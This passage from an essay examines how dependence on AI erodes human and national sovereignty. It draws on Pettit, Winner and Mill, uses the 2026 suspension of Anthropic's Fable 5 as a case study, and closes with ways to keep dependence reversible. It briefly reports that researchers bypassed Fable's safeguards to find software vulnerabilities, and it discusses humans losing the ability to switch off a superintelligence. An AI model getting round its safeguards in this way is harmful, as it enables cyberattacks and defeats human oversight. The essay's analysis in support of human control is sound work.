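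Krasner lists four ways in which states compromise their autonomy. In conventions and contracts, rulers agree to limits because they expect to gain. In coercion and imposition, a stronger state makes a weaker one worse off. Gradual dependence on AI doesn't fit well into any of them. Each hospital or ministry that adopts an AI makes a voluntary bargain, much like a contract, but nobody agrees to the combined result. The members of the European Union signed treaties that listed the powers they were giving up, so opponents had a specific document to campaign against, which people who gradually come to depend on AI don't have.

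### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) revives an idea of freedom with roots in ancient Rome. Pettit imagines a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. He thinks the slave is unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment without answering to anyone. The slave would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes, but he must still hope that the master stays kind, and he has reason to flatter the master and avoid annoying him. Pettit calls this condition domination, and defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power.

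Someone can also interfere with a person without dominating her. In one of Pettit's later examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, to be returned only at 24 hours' notice. The friend may refuse him a drink tonight, but the man controls the arrangement and can end it tomorrow.

A superintelligence that always treated people well, but that they could not stop, would be like the kindly master. People might not notice when they lost the ability to stop it, but on Pettit's view they would lose their freedom at that moment, even if it never harmed them or did anything they disliked.

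Another philosopher, Matthew Kramer, challenges this with the story of a gentle giant. The giant is stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone else in his community and could easily rule them, but he has no wish to and lives alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours' freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere. If that is extremely unlikely, his strength alone barely reduces their freedom. Pettit would reply that they are free only by the giant's permission.

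Kramer's view fits ordinary life better in some respects. Almost any large group of neighbours could overpower one person living alone, but it would be odd to call her unfree for that reason. However, Kramer's villagers know the giant's character. As long as people cannot tell whether a superintelligence can be trusted, both philosophers have reason to worry about a power that nobody can check. They disagree only about an AI whose good intentions are practically certain.

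Domination also covers fewer cases than loss of control does. Pettit holds that only agents, meaning people or organised groups rather than systems or networks, can dominate. On this view, a hospital's dosing software dominates nobody, however much the hospital depends on it, because the software has no aims of its own. The company that can change or withdraw the software might dominate the hospital. Much of today's dependence on AI would therefore be a relationship between people, with customers subject to suppliers. If the world became too complex for anyone to steer, and no agent was in charge, people would have lost control without being dominated.

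### When people change their aims to suit their machines

Even people who could override a machine might stop wanting to. The political theorist Langdon Winner describes how this could happen in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argues that societies often adjust their ends to match the means they have, instead of choosing their ends first and using technology to reach them. He calls this "reverse adaptation". In his account, large technical systems come to influence the markets, politicians and public needs that are supposed to direct them, though he does not claim that machines have wills.

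An insurance company that has promised to treat its customers fairly might hand its claims to an AI. It can easily measure how quickly and consistently the AI settles them, but it has no good measure of fairness. Managers set targets for speed and consistency, staff earn bonuses for meeting them, and after ten years the company takes "good service" to mean a fast, consistent decision. It could still overrule the AI, perhaps easily, but it would no longer see an unfair decision as a mistake if it was fast and consistent.

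This problem differs from depending on an AI too heavily to switch it off. A board in that position may at least know that something is wrong and look for a substitute, which a board that has changed its aims has no reason to do.

One objection to Winner's theory is that tools have always changed what people want. Nobody wanted to telephone a friend on another continent before telephones existed, and few people regard that wish as servitude. The theory is also hard to test, because an outsider can describe the same change as surrender to a machine or as learning what really matters. The insurer's customers, for example, may really prefer a fast answer.

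Winner recommended taking technologies apart, or temporarily disconnecting from them, to learn how they had changed people's habits and aims. He called this "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who smashed machines, though his purpose was to gain knowledge. A hospital that scheduled operations by hand for a week might find that its staff would prioritize different patients than its scheduling software does.

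### Who is sovereign when the claim concerns humanity

Theories of sovereignty assume that somebody holds it, such as a king, a parliament or a people. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau placed it in the people of a state, who rule collectively through what he called the general will. Humanity as a whole has no parliament, no courts that bind everyone and no agreed way of forming a collective will. So when people warn that AI could end "human sovereignty", it is unclear whose sovereignty they mean.

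How we define sovereignty affects what would count as keeping it. Suppose twelve executives and officials could switch off the world's most powerful AI, and nobody else could influence them. Humans would still be in control, in the sense that some humans would make the final decision. For the other eight billion people, this might differ little from rule by a machine. It could even be worse, if the machine would treat them better than the twelve did. Most people would therefore want more from human sovereignty than an AI that obeys its human operators.

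A more radical objection is that humanity has nothing to lose because it has never ruled itself. Krasner argues that even states never had a golden age of sovereignty, and that every major peace treaty since 1648 has violated the model of the independent sovereign state in some way. Humanity as a whole has had even less control. Nobody decided to start the industrial revolution, and nobody votes on the world price of wheat. Markets and rival governments regularly produce results that almost nobody wants, such as arms races and a warming climate. On this view, a superintelligence would replace one uncontrolled process with another, possibly better one.

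The best reply is that people have kept the ability to change how their societies work, though that ability is spread among many groups. No single body governed the world when slavery was legal in much of it, but rebels, campaigners, soldiers and legislators ended legal slavery in one country after another, and each success made the next easier. In 1987, after scientists discovered that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out. Workers can strike, voters can remove a government, and people who dislike how others live can start a commune or a company and invite others to copy it.

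This kind of control works because different people can try different things. Suppose ten regions adopt the same harmful arrangement, and each has a 30% chance of keeping a workable alternative. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one region keeps an alternative is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

and the other nine can then copy it. If all ten regions run on the same AI, so that they keep or lose their alternatives together, the probability is only 30%. Humanity could therefore lose much of its ability to correct mistakes without ever having had a central authority that an AI could overthrow.

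The reply has limits, because this scattered ability has always been very unequal, and an enslaved person in 1800 had almost none of it. It has also often failed, or worked only after enormous suffering. Humanity therefore stands to lose something more modest than the word "sovereignty" suggests, closer to a chance of correcting mistakes than to self-rule. That would still be a serious loss, because a mistake in a system that everybody used could last a very long time.

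### Whether the loss is bad if life improves

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence that acts in humanity's best interests, whereas many arguments about losing control assume a hostile or faulty AI. As it improves, people who decide for themselves get worse results than people who follow its advice, so deciding for oneself looks irrational. Krook compares the outcome to the AI putting the whole human race under conservatorship for its own good. In a conservatorship, a judge gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone who cannot manage them.

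Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father gained control of her money, work and daily schedule in 2008. She kept performing and touring during the conservatorship. In June 2021 she told a court, "I just want my life back", and the conservatorship ended later that year. Krook takes the case to show how disempowering it feels to have someone else make all your decisions, even in your interest.

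The comparison doesn't fit his scenario very well. Spears's complaints were partly about how her guardians treated her, so we can learn little from her case about a guardian who makes no mistakes. Courts also treat conservatorship as a last resort for people who can't protect their own interests, and don't impose it merely because someone else would decide better. A brilliant investor has no right to take over his neighbour's savings, even if the neighbour would end up richer. If the same principle applied to AI, its superior judgement would not justify taking decisions away from competent adults. Finally, Spears had a judge to appeal to, whereas people who depended on a superintelligence for all their important decisions might have no independent court above it.

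Krook also holds that no reward can compensate for losing autonomy. He recalls that defenders of American slavery claimed enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His reply shows that observers can badly misjudge whether people without freedom are content, but Krook needs to show that even real contentment under a good ruler would be worthless. People do trade autonomy for other goods when they join armies, take monastic vows of obedience or accept anaesthesia, although most give up control over only part of their lives or do so for a limited time.

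Krook gives self-driving cars as the best example in favor of letting machines decide. In insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. If that reduction held for all driving, a country with 100,000 injury claims a year would have 8,000, and anyone who defended the freedom to drive would have to explain why it was worth 92,000 more claims a year. Krook replies by imagining a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. But her best interests include her friendships as well as her safety, so a better AI would weigh both and drive her to the party. Krook could still object that she goes only because the AI has decided to let her, which is Pettit's complaint about the kindly master.

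Supporters of a benevolent superintelligence can also argue that one citizen among 50 million already has almost no influence over her government, so she would lose very little. People who live under violent or corrupt rulers might gain a great deal, and may find it harder than citizens of rich democracies to put self-government first. Krook mostly discusses personal autonomy, such as choosing a job or a partner, while sovereignty concerns who has the final say over a society. Under a good ruler, people could lose collective control over their institutions and still choose their own careers and partners.

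Much of the case against such a ruler rests on the possibility of error. Suppose a good ruler improves life by 10 points a year, compared with life today, and a bad one makes it worse by 50. People need two years to recognise a bad ruler. If they have a veto, they can then return to their present way of life. Over 50 years, the expected results are:

| Chance that the ruler is good | With a veto | Without a veto | Value of the veto |
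|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 440 | 200 | 240 |
| 99% | 494 | 470 | 24 |
| 100% | 500 | 500 | 0 |

If people are 90% sure of the AI, its rule is better than present life even without a veto, but a veto more than doubles the gain, even though they would probably never use it. The veto becomes less valuable as people become surer of the AI, and would have no value if they were completely certain. Nobody could be that certain, especially about a system that might change over 50 years. In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Clark (2026) makes the general point that protecting people's welfare does not entail preserving their veto.

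In the last row of the table, a veto can matter only if self-government is valuable in itself. John Stuart Mill discussed almost this case in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed all the affairs of a passive people. He thought people who never decided anything important would lose the ability to think about public affairs, and eventually the interest in doing so. This is partly another argument about results, because it treats active, capable people as something a good society should produce. The despot might try to answer this argument by giving people some decisions to practise on, though they would know the despot could reverse any of them.

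Another version of the argument is that some decisions belong to the people they concern, even if a machine would choose better. A superintelligence might find a baby name that the parents and the child would like better than any the parents could think of, but many parents would still refuse to let it choose. Much of politics is similar. Some questions may have no correct answer until people have argued about them, such as how much of a city should be quiet, what children should learn about their country's past and which buildings should be preserved. A superintelligence could predict what people would decide, but they would not yet have decided it.

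This argument is convincing for choices that express who people are or how they want to live together. It is much weaker for choices about drug doses or traffic-light timing, where most people only want the right result. It also does not show that self-government outweighs every other good. A parent whose child was dying of a disease that only the AI could cure would have a strong reason to accept its rule, even if she thought giving up self-government was a loss.

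### Choosing dependence for oneself and for others

The man who gave away the key to his alcohol cupboard limited his own choices for as long as he wanted the limit. A society could depend on AI in a similar way if its members had agreed to the arrangement and it could take back control with reasonable notice, which might mean years. A country that needed three years to retrain its doctors would not be free to stop using its medical AI tomorrow, but it could still decide to stop and carry out that decision once the doctors were ready.

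Permanent dependence is harder to justify, even if people choose it freely. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because respect for a person's freedom cannot require others to help him give it up permanently. An adult who understands the bargain might still claim the right to make it, but that right would not let him bind other people. Rousseau wrote that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, who are born free and have not agreed to the bargain.

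The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain made a related objection to Bodin and Hobbes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought they were wrong to suppose that a people could permanently transfer its authority to a ruler who would no longer be accountable to it. He opposed this idea so strongly that he wanted political philosophers to stop using the word "sovereignty". His argument would also apply to a permanent transfer of authority to a superintelligence, however wisely it ruled.

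A transfer of power can be revocable in law and still be hard to reverse in practice. The United Kingdom had pooled some of its powers with the other members of the European Union, and in 2016 it voted to take them back. It had very few experienced trade negotiators, because European officials had done that work for more than forty years. It recruited and trained new ones within a few years, partly because other countries still had experts it could hire. If a superintelligence did nearly all the world's skilled work, people who wanted to stop depending on it would have no experts elsewhere to hire.

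Every generation limits the next one's choices. People inherit a language, a road network, a national debt and nuclear waste without agreeing to them, and few would call this domination. In most of these cases, however, the heirs keep some ability to change what they inherit. They can move a road or renegotiate a debt, though at some cost. Dependence on AI would be different if the heirs no longer had the skills and institutions needed to change it.

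Later generations might be content with the arrangement. Their contentment would deserve some weight, since it would be arrogant to tell happy people that they are miserable. But it would be weak evidence of consent, because they would never have known another way of living and, by Winner's argument, their aims might have changed to suit the machines. Better evidence would be that many of them had lived without the AI for a while, could have continued, and chose to return.

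A person born fifty years after the last human-run hospital closed might have the same legal right to switch off the medical AI as her grandparents had. Her grandparents could have used that right by keeping some of their doctors in practice, but she would have to wait while people learned medicine again, and the only available teacher might be the AI she wanted to replace.

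## What happens to states that depend on another country's AI

No country depends on a superintelligence yet, but governments and companies around the world already rely on AI models that foreign companies run on their own computers. Their most immediate worry is that someone abroad will switch the AI off. In June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models were switched off for all users three days after their release.

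### How control of a hub becomes power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that the mutual dependence created by trade, which many people once hoped would discourage conflict, is often lopsided. Networks such as payment systems and the internet tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect". It can also cut other countries off, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

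One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that runs the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and the European Union, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. The banks still had their staff and money but could no longer easily do business abroad.

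To use a hub this way, a government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub. The United States clearly had the hubs, because a few American companies make most of the leading AI models. Until June 2026, it was much less clear that the US government had the legal means to cut off foreign users.

An AI model is a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT in one respect. A bank cannot leave SWIFT unless the banks it deals with move too, but a software company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, whatever its customers use. Withdrawing a model therefore hurts foreign users mainly to the extent that the next-best model is worse.

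### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small number of approved partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no specific details of the security concern. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both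 models for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In the letter, Commerce applied this rule to foreigners from every country, including allies.

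Both grounds depend on counting remote use of a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt this, because users receive Fable's answers but not its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to such access. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on many of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. But under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export merely because an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code, and distillation looks similar.

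Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for its evidence and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies, as they believed the law required. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

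The legal case for the order was weak, but that gave users almost no protection. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but complied within hours. The letter threatened prosecution, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A court might eventually have struck the order down, but a customer in Paris lost access to the model on the first evening.

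### Who lost access and what they did instead

The shutdown interrupted Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. InformatiqueNews' *Claude Fable 5* reports that the European Union had only just secured access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and that companies, researchers and health organisations had also been trying out the models.

am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian report, describes what users experienced. New conversations went to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, or to whichever model the user had chosen as a default. Conversations already under way in Fable ended with an error. Software that called Fable directly stopped working until its developers pointed it at something else.

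The loudest complaint came from an American company, Legion LegalTech in San Jose, which makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers who work from Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion was seeking an urgent court order, so it had a strong incentive to describe its losses this way, and it had been able to use Fable for only three days. It argued that it could never regain the competitive ground it was losing, but rivals that used Fable had also lost access to it.

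Data from OpenRouter, a service developers use to access hundreds of models, give a rough idea of how people responded. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) finds that Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. The analysis concludes that GLM took customers from Anthropic.

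The figures are weaker evidence than they look. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the shutdown, and a cheap, capable new model would have gained users anyway. The daily figures in the same analysis also imply that GLM already had a share of between 1 and 2% before the release. Anthropic's share ended below its level before Fable came out, but total traffic was growing, so its models still did about a fifth more work than in that earlier week. Switching models is also unusually easy for developers on OpenRouter, which exists for that purpose.

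All this suggests that most users coped without much trouble. But Fable was only three days old and good substitutes were available, so hardly anyone had become dependent on it. Withdrawing every American model from a country that had used them for five years would be much more disruptive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that some companies may not know which of their systems rely on a particular model, especially if their software automatically switches to the newest model.

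### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. When it announced this, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners.

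Anthropic had to make concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company had found that several older and weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order had removed an ability that anyone could still get from other models.

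Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, advance copies of its misuse reports, and computing power for government testing. So the US government used its power to cut off access and gained a better view of what Anthropic was doing, much as Farrell and Newman's theory would suggest. Foreign customers got the model back in a slightly more restrictive form, on terms that Anthropic and the US government had settled between themselves.

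The government's reasons for relenting are less certain. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets pointed to industry criticism and fear that foreign competitors would gain ground, but that officials did not confirm this.

### The Criminal Court and Cursor

Governments worried about this kind of power before Fable. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

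Microsoft says that it never stopped or suspended its services to the Court as an institution, and that it was in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The statement does not specify who decided to disconnect him. Later that year, the Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. The possibility that an American order could one day force Microsoft to cut off the Court would have been reason enough to switch, even if Microsoft's account is accurate.

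A supplier can also withdraw for business reasons. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX, the maker of Grok, had bought. According to Tunguz's *The Great Segmentation*, OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract. It proposed to stop on 12 November, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare. Cursor already used models from several companies, so it was better prepared than a customer with a single supplier. No government was involved, which shows that a country could lose access to a model even while on excellent terms with Washington.

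### What independence would cost

In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, European researchers agreed that the Fable shutdown was a warning but disagreed about what to do. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy said that digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, rather than being self-sufficient.

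Some researchers want Europe to build its own models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the European aircraft maker, with joint investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. South Korea already runs a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. However, Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen noted that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity, and that Mistral, the leading French AI company, has fallen far behind. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought Europe would need several suppliers of its own, which would multiply the expense.

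A national model also needs customers. Suppose it makes a company's staff 10% less productive than the best foreign model would. The company would lose 10% of its output by using the national model all year, but only about 0.6% by using the foreign model and switching to the national one during a three-week suspension. It would therefore rather keep the national model in reserve, but a developer with no regular customers will struggle to pay for the next version. Taxpayers could cover the shortfall, as they do for armies that governments hope never to use. European companies already seem to reason this way. Most put performance ahead of sovereignty, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

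Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with models like Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. A contract alone would not have helped in June, since Legion had one and Anthropic still had to obey its government. Trade threats are more relevant because they put pressure on the government. Europe has some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But using it could start a wider trade war, and smaller countries have nothing comparable.

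Buying from several suppliers is cheaper, and protects a customer if one company fails or refuses to supply it. It offers much less protection against a government with authority over all of them. In the same month as the Fable order, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Japan suggested that it might switch from Anthropic to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would have left it dependent on the same government.

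### Open models and the four-month lag

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run a copy. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a ministry keeps in its own data centre. Such models are also cheap. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens (pieces of text) generated, while Fable cost $50, about 14 times as much. The real saving varies, because some models use far more tokens for the same task. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

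The main drawback of open models is that they are less capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that they trail the best closed models by about four months. DeepSeek, judging its own models, put the lag at three to six months. For most purposes, this lag matters little. A tax office would hardly notice if it had to use the AI of four months ago. The lag matters much more when an attacker has the better model. A power company defending itself with an older model might miss a weakness that an attacker finds with a newer one.

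How much ability a lag represents depends on the speed of progress. If the length of task that the best AI can complete doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind can handle tasks of this relative length:

2^(−L/D)

With a lag of four months:

| Time for task length to double | Task length the fallback can handle, compared with the best model |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 71% |
| 4 months | 50% |
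| 2 months | 25% |
| 1 month | 6% |

The same four-month gap could therefore be a nuisance today and a serious handicap in a few years. The table's figures also hold only if developers of open models speed up as much as the leaders do. If the leaders instead doubled their pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, and everyone else continued at the old one, a 4-month gap would grow to 16 months after a year, because the leaders would have made 24 months of progress by the old standard and the others 12. If task length doubled every four months at the old pace, the fallback could then handle only tasks a sixteenth as long as those the leading models could.

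The gap could also shrink. Developers of open models can learn from published research, train their models on the output of leading ones, and use AI in their own work. However, estimates of the lag cover only models that outsiders can test, and Anthropic has more advanced ones that it hasn't released. A foreign government may therefore be further behind the supplier than behind the supplier's customers.

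Countries also can't assume that developers will keep publishing their best models. Hein warned against relying on companies for this, and Tunguz reports that in late August Z.ai put its flagship model behind a review tied to the revenue of the companies that host it. A ministry could keep using its old copy, but that copy would fall further behind every month. Several of the best open models are Chinese, so a European government that adopts one still depends on a foreign developer for the next version and would have to check the current one for hidden flaws.

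### Chips and cloud services

A country that holds a model's weights still needs somewhere to run them. The European Union has noted that it relies on suppliers outside the bloc for more than 80% of key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In May 2026 the French defence company Thales agreed with Google to offer a "sovereign cloud" in Germany. Such arrangements can keep data under local management, but they still use an American company's technology.

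What a country could still do after losing a foreign supplier depends on what it had been buying:

| What comes from abroad | What a cut-off stops | What the country can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the supplier's computers | All use, within hours | Switch to another model |
| A cloud service that runs the country's own copy | Use of that copy, and perhaps access to data | Move the work to computers at home, if it has enough |
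| Chips | New deliveries and spare parts | Run its existing chips until they wear out |
| Open weights | New versions | Keep using its present copy |

A country cut off from foreign chips has more time to respond than one cut off from foreign models, because the chips it already uses keep working. But chips are much harder to replace. A company can switch models in an afternoon, while a country would need many years to build an advanced chip factory and its supply chain.

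The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells it models. China now has its own chips, though they are less advanced than the best, and its own models, which are a few months behind the leaders. But it has an enormous home market and thousands of AI researchers, so its success is weak evidence that Portugal or Kenya could do the same. In June, Britain's government responded to questions about sovereignty by citing its £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, which should help it run models at home but will not make it independent of foreign manufacturers.

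### Where the comparison with superintelligence ends

The Fable order was an effective override, and hundreds of millions of users lost the model that evening. In Pettit's terms, the foreign users had been subject to American power even before anyone used that power. Britain kept every legal power over its own territory, but none of those powers could have restored Fable. Humans can therefore keep effective control of AI while most of the world's governments lose sovereignty.

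Countries that rely on foreign AI worry that someone else will switch it off, while people who relied on a superintelligence would worry that nobody could switch it off. Both problems get worse as it becomes harder to manage without the AI, so the same substitutes would help with both. But a country that had secured its access to AI could still be unable to switch off a superintelligence.

The people behind a foreign supplier also want things from their customers. Anthropic wants revenue, and the US government wants allies, trade and a lead over China. Customers can therefore negotiate with them, and in this case access returned in less than three weeks. American companies can sue, and members of Congress can demand explanations. If that fails, customers can eventually find another supplier. A superintelligence might need nothing that people could withhold, and the only replacement might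 be another superintelligence.

National ownership solves only the political part of the problem. A French hospital that replaced an American scheduling system with a French one would no longer have to worry about the US Commerce Department. But if its staff could no longer schedule by hand, its board could not switch off the French system any more easily than the American one. Ministers might be less willing to try after spending billions on a national champion and telling voters it made the country independent.

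Independence can also make a dangerous system harder to stop. An open model is a good fallback because governments can keep their own copies, but no one can recall those copies. A single order shut down Fable within hours. No single order could do the same if researchers found a serious fault in a model that fifty governments had installed in their own data centres. Each government would have to decide for itself whether to shut the model down, and those that depended on it most would have the strongest reason to keep it running.

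## How dependence on AI can be kept reversible

A government that found a serious fault in its AI could switch the system off far more easily if its staff could still do the most urgent work themselves. That ability costs money and fades unless someone keeps checking it. Governments and companies can measure it and work out how much more is worth paying for.

### Measuring whether people could go back

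Suppose a hospital uses AI for four essential jobs. For each, it records how long patients can safely go without the service and how long staff took to restore it by hand in the last drill. It also counts the people who can do the job and estimates how long changing suppliers would take.

| Job | Longest safe gap | Time to restore without AI | Staff who can do it | Time to change supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
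| Drug doses | 1 hour | 40 minutes | 30 | 6 months |
| Blood-test results | 2 hours | 90 minutes | 12 | 4 months |
| Operating schedule | 1 day | 3 days | 2 | 2 months |
| Bed allocation | 4 hours | Never tested | Unknown | 2 months |

The hospital has tested three of its four fallbacks, but only two restored the service in time. So 50% of its critical jobs have a fallback that worked in a test. Managers who counted written plans instead could report 100%.

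The number of staff can also be misleading. A week has 168 hours, so covering one job day and night takes about five people working 35 hours each. The 12 people who can process blood tests by hand may also be among the 30 who can set doses. The hospital would then be short of staff if all the systems failed together, and drills that test one system at a time would not reveal the shortage.

The time the hospital would need to switch to another supplier's AI matters if its current supplier goes bankrupt or a foreign government cuts off access, but it does not show whether the hospital could manage without AI.

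### What a fallback is worth

By the decision rule for overrides, people should stop a system when the probability of a serious fault exceeds the cost of stopping divided by the harm that stopping would avoid. With 1,000 at stake, a fallback that cuts the cost of stopping from 300 to 60 lowers that threshold from 30% to 6%. How much this saves depends on how reliable the warnings are:

| Chance that a warning is right | Expected loss without the fallback | Expected loss with the fallback | Gain per warning |
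|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 (carry on) | 30 (carry on) | 0 |
| 20% | 200 (carry on) | 60 (stop) | 140 |
| 50% | 300 (stop) | 60 (stop) | 240 |

Suppose the fallback costs 50 a year. If a 20% warning arrives every year, the fallback saves 140 a year and is worth buying. If such a warning arrives once a decade, it saves only 14 a year. But systems also break down without anyone deciding to stop them, and the fallback saves 240 each time that happens. One breakdown every five years adds 48 a year, which raises the total saving to 62, so the fallback is again worth buying.

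A company that bears only a tenth of the harm from a fault has less reason to buy the fallback. If a warning means a 20% chance of a fault, the company expects to lose only 20 by carrying on, but would pay 60 to stop. It would therefore carry on, and the fallback would save it nothing on warnings. A law could force the company to keep a fallback, but the company would still have no reason to use it when a warning came. Someone who answers to the public would also need the power to order a stop.

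A fallback doesn't have to replace everything the AI does. Take the imaginary insurer whose AI settles 50,000 claims a day. If one claim in 20 is urgent, such as one for a family's flooded home, and one person can settle 25 a day by hand, then 100 people could handle the urgent claims, a tenth of the staff the insurer once employed. The other customers would have to wait, which is bearable for someone with a dented car if the wait lasts days instead of months.

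### Drills, spare staff and second suppliers

Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its own servers at random during working hours, so its engineers have to design services that survive the loss. In September 2014 Amazon, which hosts Netflix's systems, had to restart many of its machines. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers were restarted and 22 of those did not come back, but that its service never went down.

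This is good evidence that drills can work, though only for machines that take over from other machines. A hospital can't switch off its dosing system at random, because the drill itself could injure someone. It could ask staff to work out doses by hand and compare them with the system's, but that wouldn't test the staff under time pressure. Managers may also hold drills on quiet days with extra staff. People also cheat, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's preliminary tests.

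Experienced staff can make up for a poor plan. When a cyberattack disabled thousands of computers at the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants switched to manual work, and retired employees came back to help. But a company that relies on retired employees loses its fallback once they can no longer work. Paying people to stand by is not enough either, since Bainbridge's operators lost their skills by only watching. The insurer's 100 people would need to settle real claims every week, which costs more than letting the AI do it, so the company would have a financial reason to cut the practice every year.

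Using several suppliers protects a buyer only if it can move between them. The British bank TSB spent more than two years preparing to move its customers from its former owner's computer system to a new one. When it made the move in April 2018, up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts, and the failure cost the bank about £330 million. Its performance tests had covered only one of the two new data centres. TSB had chosen the date and had the old supplier's cooperation, which a buyer cut off in an emergency would not have.

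Another method is to let AI's authority lapse unless people renew it. When the US Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it set 16 provisions to expire after about four years. It then made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in March 2020, after several renewals, when the House and the Senate could not agree. Expiry dates can therefore work, but renewal easily becomes a habit, and it would become one faster if a lapse stopped a hospital's dosing. A stricter rule would allow renewal only if staff had recently done the work without AI. If they had lost that ability, they would find out while they could still recover it.

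### Decisions that people might refuse to delegate

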